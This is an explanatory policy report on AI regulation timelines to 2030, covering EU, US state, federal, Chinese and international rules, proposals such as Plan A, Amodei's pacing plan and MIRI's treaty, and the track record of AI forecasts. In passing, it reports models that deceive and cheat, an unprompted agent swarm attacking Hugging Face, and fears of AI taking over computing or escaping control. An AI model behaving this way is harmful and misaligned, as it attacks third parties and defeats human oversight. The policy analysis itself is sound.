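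Any proposal that comes out of a review still has to become law. The Omnibus went from proposal to law quickly, in a little over eight months. At that speed, a proposal published with the August 2029 review would take effect in about April 2030. The original Act took more than three years, which would move that date to late 2032. Unless the Commission acts before its deadlines, the rules in 2029 will probably look much like those already scheduled, apart from any further delays.

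### American state laws

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so the binding American dates for developers of the most capable models come from the states.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main duties | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with stricter duties if annual revenue is above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
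| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Publish safety plans, report incidents | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Audits | 2028 |

Under SB 53, a large developer must explain how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and review this framework every year. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. From 2027, the state must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents and consider whether the law's definitions need updating.

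SB 53 also covers models that companies use only internally. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. California officials may therefore learn about a dangerous unreleased model before European officials do, although only from the company's own account.

New York's law resembles California's but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. A company that complies in California will have most of the paperwork ready for New York, so the shorter deadline may be the most important difference in practice.

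As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 proposed letting state-approved private organisations certify AI models, and the state's AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. Neither version required developers to commission an audit. The Illinois audits could therefore matter more than their scheduled date suggests, because California and New York rely mainly on companies' descriptions of their own precautions.

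### Federal attempts to override the states

Federal pre-emption, in which a national law replaces state laws on the same subject, could cancel every state date above. The Senate rejected one attempt in July 2025, voting 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

President Trump then tried to do something similar without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The Federal Trade Commission said in a July draft statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's, according to Broadband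 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

None of these is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor the agency has the power to cancel state laws. Federal pressure can still lead states to weaken their laws. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

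Several proposals in Congress would settle the question by law:

- **June 2026:** a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan included a three-year ban on state laws about AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).
- **July:** the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.
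- **September:** Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would override state AI laws but also give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models.
- **19 November:** Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override only weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place.

These differences could affect whether state laws take effect on schedule. A three-year ban passed by Congress in mid-2027 would last until mid-2030 and, if it covered existing laws, would delay the Illinois audits. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covers the main subjects of all three state laws, though lawyers would probably argue over whether "new" obligations include those states have already enacted. Under Trahan's revision, the Illinois audits would survive unless the federal audit rules were at least as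 strict.

Industry's main argument for federal preemption is that companies can't follow fifty different sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, said on a panel in December that some state laws require companies to check users' ages while others limit the information they can keep for those checks. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also quotes the reply of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah: "three years is a lifetime in AI". EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to adopt the strongest state protections as the national standard.

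The industry argument is much weaker for frontier developers than for businesses in general. California and New York impose similar requirements on a small number of very large companies, which can afford to meet both deadlines. An ordinary company that uses AI to screen job applicants in thirty states has a better case, but most of its problems come from laws that the FRONTIER Act would not change.

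Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which makes a broad ban on state laws less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, and that her new version adds audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement. Bills still pending will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

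Neither party can pass a federal law alone, because neither has the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate. Democrats are also well short of the two-thirds in each house needed to override a veto by Trump, whose term ends in January 2029. A deal is possible, because industry wants a national standard and Democrats want safety rules. Without a deal, the state laws will probably take effect on their scheduled dates.

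### China's rules

China has several binding regulations on AI but no single comprehensive law like the EU's. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to control what it produces, and those whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Companies offering generative AI to the public have also had to label AI-generated content since September 2025. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that rules on AI services that imitate people would take effect that month, and that ByteDance and Alibaba were disabling some custom agents as a result.

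The filing requirement gives officials a say before a product is launched, which neither the EU nor the American states have for general-purpose models. But the 2023 rules don't cover AI that companies develop without offering to the public in mainland China, so they are, like the EU's rules, poorly suited to supervising a model that a company uses only for its own research.

All these rules already apply, so none of them will take effect between 2027 and 2030. China could still add new rules in those years. In late December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules on AI that imitates people, and the final rules took effect less than seven months later. Because the government can act that fast, the lack of scheduled dates is weak evidence about what will be in force in 2029.

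### International dates

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with many more members than the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Governments that join must make sure public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have more freedom over how to deal with private companies and can exempt national security altogether.

The treaty has no fixed start date. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. Each government has two years from joining to report on what it has done to implement the treaty. A country that joined in mid-2027 would owe its first report by mid-2029.

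The United Nations has scheduled meetings on AI governance but no binding rules for AI developers. In August 2025, its General Assembly created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. It also created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve three-year terms and write an annual report for the dialogue. The first terms began in early 2026 and end in 2029. The panel could give governments a shared set of facts, but it can't require anyone to act on them.

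### The calendar to 2030

| Year | Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2 December | EU: ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images; marking duty for older generative AI |
| 2027 | 1 January | New York: RAISE Act takes effect. California: yearly incident summaries begin |
| | 2 August | EU: deadline for general-purpose models sold before August 2025; each country should have a supervised test scheme for new AI |
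| | 2 December | EU: high-risk duties for hiring, credit, policing and similar uses |
| | During the year | UN: Global Dialogue in New York |
| 2028 | During the year | Illinois: audits |
| | 2 August | EU: high-risk duties for AI in regulated products; report on the AI Office's powers |
| 2029 | Early in the year | UN: first scientific panel's terms end |
| | 2 August | EU: review of the whole Act |
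| 2030 | 2 August | EU: deadline for older high-risk systems used by public authorities |
| | 31 December | EU: deadline for older AI in large border, visa and police databases |

Most of these dates come from legislation drafted before METR's November report, and none of the scheduled measures addresses a speedup in AI research. OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher, March 2028, comes before both EU reviews. If AI takes over research in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, developers will work mainly under the rules that already apply at the end of 2026, plus New York's law.

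### One developer's obligations to 2029

A hypothetical American company with €2 billion in annual turnover starts training a model in January 2027 and plans to sell it in Europe from June. The training will use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU AI Act requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Since the company planned the training run, it can't wait until the model is finished to notify the Commission.

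| Year | Due in the EU | Also due in the US if the model passes 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Notify the Commission, appoint an EU representative, complete the documents and risk tests, mark generated content from launch | Publish safety plans in California and New York, and report incidents to both states |
| 2028 | Keep the documents and risk assessments up to date, report serious incidents, answer the AI Office's questions | The same, plus the Illinois audit |
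| 2029 | The same as in 2028 | The same as in 2028, unless Congress has overridden the state laws |

The model, trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is below the threshold in California and New York. If the company used four times as much computing power, the model would exceed that threshold, and the company's revenue would make it a large developer, subject to the strictest duties. In Europe, the company would have the same basic duties for either model.

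The new model has to comply from its first day on sale, but the chatbot that the company has sold since 2024 doesn't have to comply until August 2027. The company might withdraw that chatbot from Europe instead of completing the paperwork for an old product.

The company can face further duties depending on what it builds with the model. If it launches a tool for sorting job applications in January 2028, the high-risk rules will apply immediately, but if it launches the same tool in October 2027, the tool will be exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption may not last long, since AI companies update their products often and replacing the underlying model could count as a significant change.

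The European Commission can fine a company up to €60 million, or 3% of its turnover, for breaking the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The chance of a fine depends on the AI Office's staff and priorities. The Commission is due to publish its review of the Act in August 2029, including any changes it wants to make to the rules for 2030 and beyond.

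## Government strategies and proposed plans for governing advanced AI

The laws due to take effect by 2030 barely address AI that helps to build its own successors. Governments have also published strategies, which set out what they want from AI but bind few companies. Researchers and the head of one AI company have proposed much stronger rules, but no government has adopted them. Officials are already working towards the target dates in the strategies, while the dates in the proposals depend on somebody agreeing to them.

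### China's targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

China's State Council, its cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, with goals for three dates.

| Date | Technology | Core AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the world's most advanced countries | More than 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs, and some technologies that lead the world | More than 400 billion yuan |
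| 2030 | The world's main centre of AI innovation | More than 1 trillion yuan |

China met its 2020 industrial goal, narrowly or easily depending on what counts as "core", with estimates running from about 150 billion to 300 billion yuan. It far exceeded its 2025 goal. In January 2026 the industry ministry expected the 2025 figure to exceed 1.2 trillion yuan, three times the goal for that year and already above the 2030 goal. Much of that came from a worldwide chatbot boom that was unforeseen in 2017, so it is weak evidence that the plan worked.

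The technological goals are harder to judge. In 2020 no Chinese company had a public language model to match GPT-3, though several were very good at facial recognition. By 2025 DeepSeek and Alibaba were releasing some of the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, so China can reasonably claim to have met the goal for "some technologies". The "main centre" goal for 2030 is vague enough for China to claim success through open models and robots even if American companies still have the most capable systems.

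In August 2025 China's State Council added its "AI Plus" targets, which call for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It did not define the rate precisely. A phone with a built-in assistant might count even if its owner never uses it, so officials will probably be able to report that they met the 2027 target. The targets are for adoption, so China could meet them with AI no better than today's.

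### The American plan and the White House Accord

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends more than 90 steps for federal agencies, most of them without a deadline. It aims to speed up innovation, expand data centres and power supply, and export American AI to allies. It tells agencies to remove rules that hold AI back, encourages open models, and suggests steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome laws.

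The plan addresses security as well as speed. It asks a government testing centre to examine leading models for national security risks, and proposes checking the location of advanced chips to catch smuggling. Those checks would also help verify a treaty, although the administration wants them for export controls. A new president could drop the plan in January 2029.

President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title doesn't mean AI that surpasses people. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but no court can enforce it.

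Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the Accord but thinks voluntary promises are too weak. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) ("Anthropic's chief proposes limits on model training") reports his argument that one company breaking its commitments is enough to endanger the public. Competition makes this more likely, because a company gains most from breaking a promise when its rivals keep theirs.

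### The US–China dialogue

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in late September to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' accounts, which match closely except that the Americans write "super intelligence" and the Chinese write "AI". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November.

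The results by early December were modest. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the two sides "expect to exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release. He also told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement included this agreement. The agreement is broader than the November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but without a text it is unclear what would violate it.

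In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology analyst Paul Triolo says that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. The United States has no federal law requiring companies to report such incidents, and California's law usually gives them 15 days, so a Chinese official could learn of a break-in from the news before the US government received the company's report.

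Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's results may be near the limit of what the United States and China can agree on, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. An incident channel could still prevent one side from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it would not slow AI development in either country.

### Plan A: a deal to delay superintelligence by ten years

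*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, asks for far more. It argues that a race to superintelligence could end in two unacceptable ways: people could lose control of AI, or a handful of executives or officials could control it alone and use it to dominate everyone else. Buteau's *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes Plan A as an attempt to avoid both outcomes without permanently stopping AI development.

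| Period | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2028 | AI becomes the main issue in the US presidential election, and candidates propose increasingly drastic measures |
| 2029 | The United States and China lead an international agreement and start sharing information about AI research |
| 2030–2035 | Governments hold AI at about the level of top human experts |
| 2035–2040 | Governments keep a formal pause while researchers work on making AI safe |
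| 2040 | Development resumes, and superintelligence arrives |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint system of regulation the "linchpin". Both countries would stop AI from designing its own successors without human oversight, and each would need to verify that the other had done so. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, contributed some of Plan A's text but is not a listed co-author.

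The plan relies heavily on openness to deter and detect cheating. If companies share what they are researching, foreign inspectors can compare their claims with the chips they own and the models they release. The plan would also let many companies and countries catch up with the leaders, so nobody would be far enough ahead to gain much by cheating briefly. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) lists the slowdown, broad access to AI and radical transparency as the plan's main elements.

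Inspectors would have to find large clusters of chips, because someone could use a hidden one for a sudden superintelligence project. Suppose a government hid 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in a little under ten months. That is ten times the American states' threshold, but a hundredth of the largest run Epoch AI projected for 2030. If legal projects were already near the limit, the hidden one would gain little from training alone. It could gain much more if its researchers had also found better algorithms, which satellites can't detect and which take far fewer chips to develop.

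Life would still change quickly under the slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. According to a footnote in the plan, the average person's real wealth would grow about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling every 16 months. Governments would share some of the gains through a "Citizen's Dividend". A country that couldn't distribute them fairly would face a crisis even if the AI agreement worked perfectly.

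Critics have focused on the politics. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader who admired the plan objected that it assumes American leaders will accept the safety researchers' view of AI by 2028. The reader wrote that politicians often treat China and AI as separate subjects and don't always act on their most important foreign policy problem. The reader also asked why the government doesn't take over the AI companies, since many voters dislike them and the Defense Production Act might give a president the legal power.

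If officials came to believe that superintelligence could decide a war, they might not leave it with private companies while negotiating with China. A government takeover could make a deal easier, because one owner is simpler to inspect than many, but it would concentrate power in the way Plan A tries to prevent.

Other critics think the plan doesn't go far enough. Any agreement that leaves the world's chip factories and data centres running also leaves countries the means to break it, so a government with enough support to sign Plan A might prefer to dismantle them. But dismantling them would make late cheating more dangerous in one respect, because a country that had hidden 100,000 chips would be far ahead if nobody else had a large cluster.

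### Rules for American companies first

Less than a month after Plan A was published, four of the researchers who had worked on it and one other published *How to pace the US frontier*. It makes what the AI Futures Project calls "tentative proposals for domestic AI regulation". Daniel Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee at the end of September. By November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Eli Lifland and his colleagues wanted an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterward. The change of order makes sense because researchers who expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 would consider an agreement in 2029 too late.

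Without figures on how companies use their chips, outsiders have to take a company's word that it has paused AI development. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, it moved most of the freed chips to other models, so an inspector who saw only the figure for Astra would have reported a sharp slowdown. If companies had to disclose how many chips they used for training, experiments and customers, regulators could spot a shift like that within weeks. They still couldn't detect better algorithms from chip counts alone.

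### Amodei's two essays

In this debate, "pacing" means slowing the development of the most capable AI without stopping it. Amodei (2026) links to an open letter called Pacing the Frontier in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He once thought a slowdown made little sense because early models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Current models deceive and cheat, so he now thinks extra time to study them would be useful, and that even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

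He says he changed his mind because AI had started to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being told to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months (by March to September 2027), a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over much of the internet's computing and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

An Anthropic co-founder's September plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, as some banks do with government supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they develop AI, with government help because such agreements can break competition law. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with China and other authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps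 to pace AI development* quotes his view that companies should set standards themselves in the meantime because passing laws takes time.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turns this into an outline for American legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks of a model before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and could stop unsafe ones.
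- Evaluators would work inside every leading company.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help build later ones, and an agency could extend the wait.
- The government could block training or use if a model passed set levels of ability before its safeguards had caught up.

The federal rules would be a minimum that states could exceed. Companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed every rule, which would give them a reason to do more than the law requires.

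The waiting period is the newest idea. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). For example, if a company trained a model that could build a better one in six months, and each later model needed only half as long as the one before it, the waiting period would delay the start of each model's work on its successor.

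| Wait after each model | Successors finished within two years |
|---|---|
| None | No limit in theory |
| 14 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |

Without a wait, the build times add up to only twelve months, however many models the company makes. In practice, training time would stop the process much earlier. A fixed wait has little effect on the first step but a large effect on the later, dangerous ones. But it doesn't limit how much each model improves on the last, and a company that continuously updated one model could argue that it never had a new model to hold back.

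Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of only 14 days, with an exemption for safety research. It has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January and paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. It has moved dozens of technical staff to security and safety work, with more than 100 to follow. Amodei calls the six-week postponement "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

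Amodei's plan could shrink American companies' lead over Chinese ones, which he estimates is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead if each delayed American progress by its full length and Chinese companies didn't wait. He therefore wants to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to foreign data centres, and protect model weights from theft. The US government currently allows some chip sales to China under licence, including Nvidia's H200.

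Amodei wants America to keep its lead and use it to develop AI more cautiously, while Plan A would deter a race by letting others catch up. The evidence doesn't show whether tighter export controls would give China a reason to sign an agreement or convince its leaders that any agreement was a trick to keep them behind.

Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, approves of Amodei's opposition to overriding state laws but considers Anthropic's general safety standard "woefully inadequate". They disagree about more than individual rules. Amodei believes careful engineering can make the risks very small. If that is false for AI much smarter than people, waiting 90 days between models only postpones the problem. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have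 a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

### What Congress might pass

In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects legislation to become more likely when Democrats take over both houses in January. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate. But to override a Trump veto, Democrats would need about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

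Public opinion favours regulating AI. Wiblin cites polls in which four in five Americans want to keep safety rules even if they slow AI down, and 67% think AI is advancing too quickly while 2% think too slowly. But people can agree with a pollster without having to act on it, and Republican representatives who voted for regulation would be voting against their own president.

Narrower measures have a much better chance of passing. Wiblin thinks some could win 70 to 90 Senate votes, and that both parties would probably support requiring companies to protect their models from theft. Lau and colleagues report a bipartisan push to put stricter chip export controls into the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto because it also funds the armed forces. Of Amodei's proposals, export controls are therefore the most likely to become law soon, and a waiting period is among the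 least likely.

### The MIRI treaty

In November 2025, the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop dangerous advances until researchers knew how to make them safely. People could keep using today's safe AI applications.

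The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of *AI 2027*'s figure for GPT-4. It also requires owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips and allow inspections of it. At the H100 speed used above, a cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would be hard to break the training ban with a cluster small enough to go unregistered.

Better algorithms would gradually make a fixed limit on training compute less effective. Thomas Kwa's model for METR assumed that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. After three years at that rate, a legal 10²⁴ FLOP run would match a 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP run using the old methods, slightly more than the threshold that xAI's Grok-3 crossed in 2025. The draft therefore also bans dangerous research. This ban is necessary, but it is the hardest part to enforce because inspectors who can count chips would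 struggle to find ten people working on an algorithm in an ordinary office.

### The case for lighter rules

The Trump administration regards most of these proposals as a threat. At the November summit of Pacific Rim leaders in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said "we have to be careful" with AI. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside his company.

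David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, has made the fullest case against testing before release. He thinks companies such as Anthropic exaggerate AI's dangers well beyond the evidence, though he doesn't deny that superintelligence or mass unemployment could be a real problem. In August he called a proposed regulator a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his warning that aviation and drug regulators take years to approve products, and that China would win if AI companies had to wait for similar approval.

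Years of testing would ruin a product that is out of date in six months. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days that applies only to using the model for further AI research, and licensed private testers could share the work during that time. But agencies can extend the wait, and officials will be blamed more for approving a dangerous model than for delaying a safe one, so waits could easily grow longer.

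Sacks also accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to keep out competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI safe but not about controlling officials who could switch it off. Rules that apply only to the largest developers would spare most start-ups, but not those trying to become one of the largest. A president with the power to block models could also use it against a company he disliked.

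Supporters of open models also worry about these rules. When a developer releases a model's weights, universities and small companies can study, adapt and run the model without permission. A waiting period or a power to withdraw a model works only while the developer controls every copy, so strict versions of these rules would probably end open releases of the most capable models. That would be welcome to people who fear misuse but not to those who fear a few companies controlling AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang as having been on opposite sides all year over China and open models. Their companies also have commercial interests here, since Nvidia sells more chips if more companies can build AI, and Anthropic gains if its rivals can't give models away.

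*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the presidential veto is useful because it could push Congress towards light rules that address the main concerns. That is plausible for incident reporting or model security, but less so for AI that speeds up its own development, where the two sides disagree about whether there is a problem to solve.

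### The plans compared

| Plan | Who must act | Needed by 2029 | How outsiders check | Forecast it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI Plus | Ministries and companies | 70% adoption by 2027, then most of the way to 90% | Official statistics | Useful agents, no date for anything stronger |
| US Action Plan | Federal agencies | Fewer rules, more data centres and exports | Public records | AI matters greatly to national power, no date |
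| White House Accord | Six companies | Controls, auditors and board committees in place | The auditors | None |
| US–China dialogue | Both governments | A working incident channel | Each side relies on the other's reports | Serious accidents are possible |
| Amodei's legislation | Congress and a regulator | A law in force, with evaluators inside companies | Evaluators and official tests | AI may soon build successors without people |
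| Plan A | The US, China and later others | A signed agreement | Shared research and inspection of large clusters | Superintelligence in 2030 without action |
| MIRI's treaty | A coalition led by the US and China | Limits on training and research already in force | Tracking chips | Superintelligence could come too soon, at an unknown date |

### If AI research is automated in 2027

If AI research were automated in late 2027, Plan A as written would probably fail, because its agreement comes two years later. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from matching the best researchers to superintelligence in a few months. At that pace, superintelligence would exist before the 2028 election, and certainly before anyone signed a deal. The plan could survive if this last step took several years, as people who expect bottlenecks outside AI research believe it would.

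Amodei's legislation would also come late. Even if Congress overrode a veto in mid-2027, a regulator would still have to hire staff and license testers. The European Commission got its power to fine developers of general-purpose models two years after the AI Act became law. Until an American regulator was ready, the only waiting period would be Anthropic's 14 days, which its competitors could ignore. The White House Accord is already in place, but a company that thought it was months from winning the race would have a strong reason to leave it.

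MIRI's treaty would have to take effect within months, faster than the United States and China have reached any comparable agreement. An emergency pause, like the one Lifland and colleagues want, is the only proposal quick enough, because a few companies or one government could start it in days. The pause would still need a way to continue once China noticed it.

People who favour lighter rules wouldn't count automation in 2027 as a failure. If American companies achieved it first and kept control, the Action Plan would have met its main aim. If they lost control, the plan would offer little beyond testing and any measures the companies had chosen to take.

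### If it comes in 2040

In that case, governments following Plan A would spend the 2030s on expensive laboratory inspections to prevent an acceleration that AI couldn't yet produce, although sharing research might help in other ways. The treaty would do more harm, because its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would forbid, for more than a decade, new models that could have improved medicine and science. A waiting period would have little effect, good or bad.

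If AI progresses more slowly, China's adoption targets and the American push for data centres would be a good fit, and Narayanan and Kapoor's view that existing regulators can handle problems as they appear would seem right. Testing whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons would still be worthwhile, because neither danger depends on AI doing its own research.

Even if advanced AI won't arrive until 2040, nobody is likely to know that by 2029, so governments have to choose policies without knowing the timeline. A few measures cost little enough to be worth having either way, such as protecting model weights from theft, requiring companies to report serious incidents and checking where advanced chips end up. These are also among the measures most likely to pass a divided government in 2027, because they wouldn't slow AI companies down by much. For the same reason, supporters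 of pacing don't think they are enough.

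## How accurate past forecasts of AI progress have been

Governments choosing AI policies without knowing the timeline can check how accurate earlier forecasts were. Most of the famous forecasts can't be graded yet because they concern AI that doesn't exist, but researchers have graded more than a hundred smaller predictions on subjects such as test scores, revenue and public opinion. Forecasters have done much better on some of these than on others.

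### Dates for human-level AI

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, a study of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to the 1950s. More than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years after they wrote. Experts gave much the same spread of dates as amateurs, and newer predictions were similar to those that had already failed. This suggests that an expert's date is weak evidence if there is no method behind it, although a prediction of "in 20 years" could still turn out to be right.

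Later forecasters explained how they reached their estimates. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Bio Anchors" report used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation AGI would need and when someone could afford it. In 2023 Tom Davidson accounted for AI's help with its own development, which moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says even 2043 now "feels on the late side", although Cotra's guesses about the computation needed still fit AI's progress since 2020. The most likely source of error is therefore the assumed growth rates. In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's model against Epoch's measurements for 2020 to 2025, which the earlier forecasters didn't have.

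When the compute required is far above today's level, a forecast's date depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. If human-level AI needed ten billion times today's effective compute, we would reach that level in 25 years with growth of 2.5x a year and in ten years with growth of 10x a year. A forecaster could be right about the requirement but give a date 15 years too late by assuming the slower rate.

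### Test scores

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, published AI forecasts he had commissioned from the company Hypermind. The best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 6.9% at the time, and the forecasters' median for 2025 was 52%. Steinhardt thought this was surprisingly bold. A Google model came close in mid-2022, about three years early, with a score of 50.3%. Of the project's four benchmarks, AI fell short of the forecast only on the one that tested robustness.

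The one-year results were far above the forecasts, partly because Hypermind's website limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. In a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*, one forecaster gave a 40% chance that his 90% range would have included the result on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, if he could have entered a wider range. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

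Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares them with those of Metaculus, Hypermind and other groups. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. He did well, but this is only one person forecasting two tests over one year.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise between June and October 2022, in which superforecasters and subject experts tried to persuade one another as well as forecast accurately. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants and the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities they gave to what AI later achieved.

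| AI result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Four surprises in the same direction suggest that both groups underestimated AI, though a single event forecast at 2.3% would be weak evidence on its own. The experts were more accurate here, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

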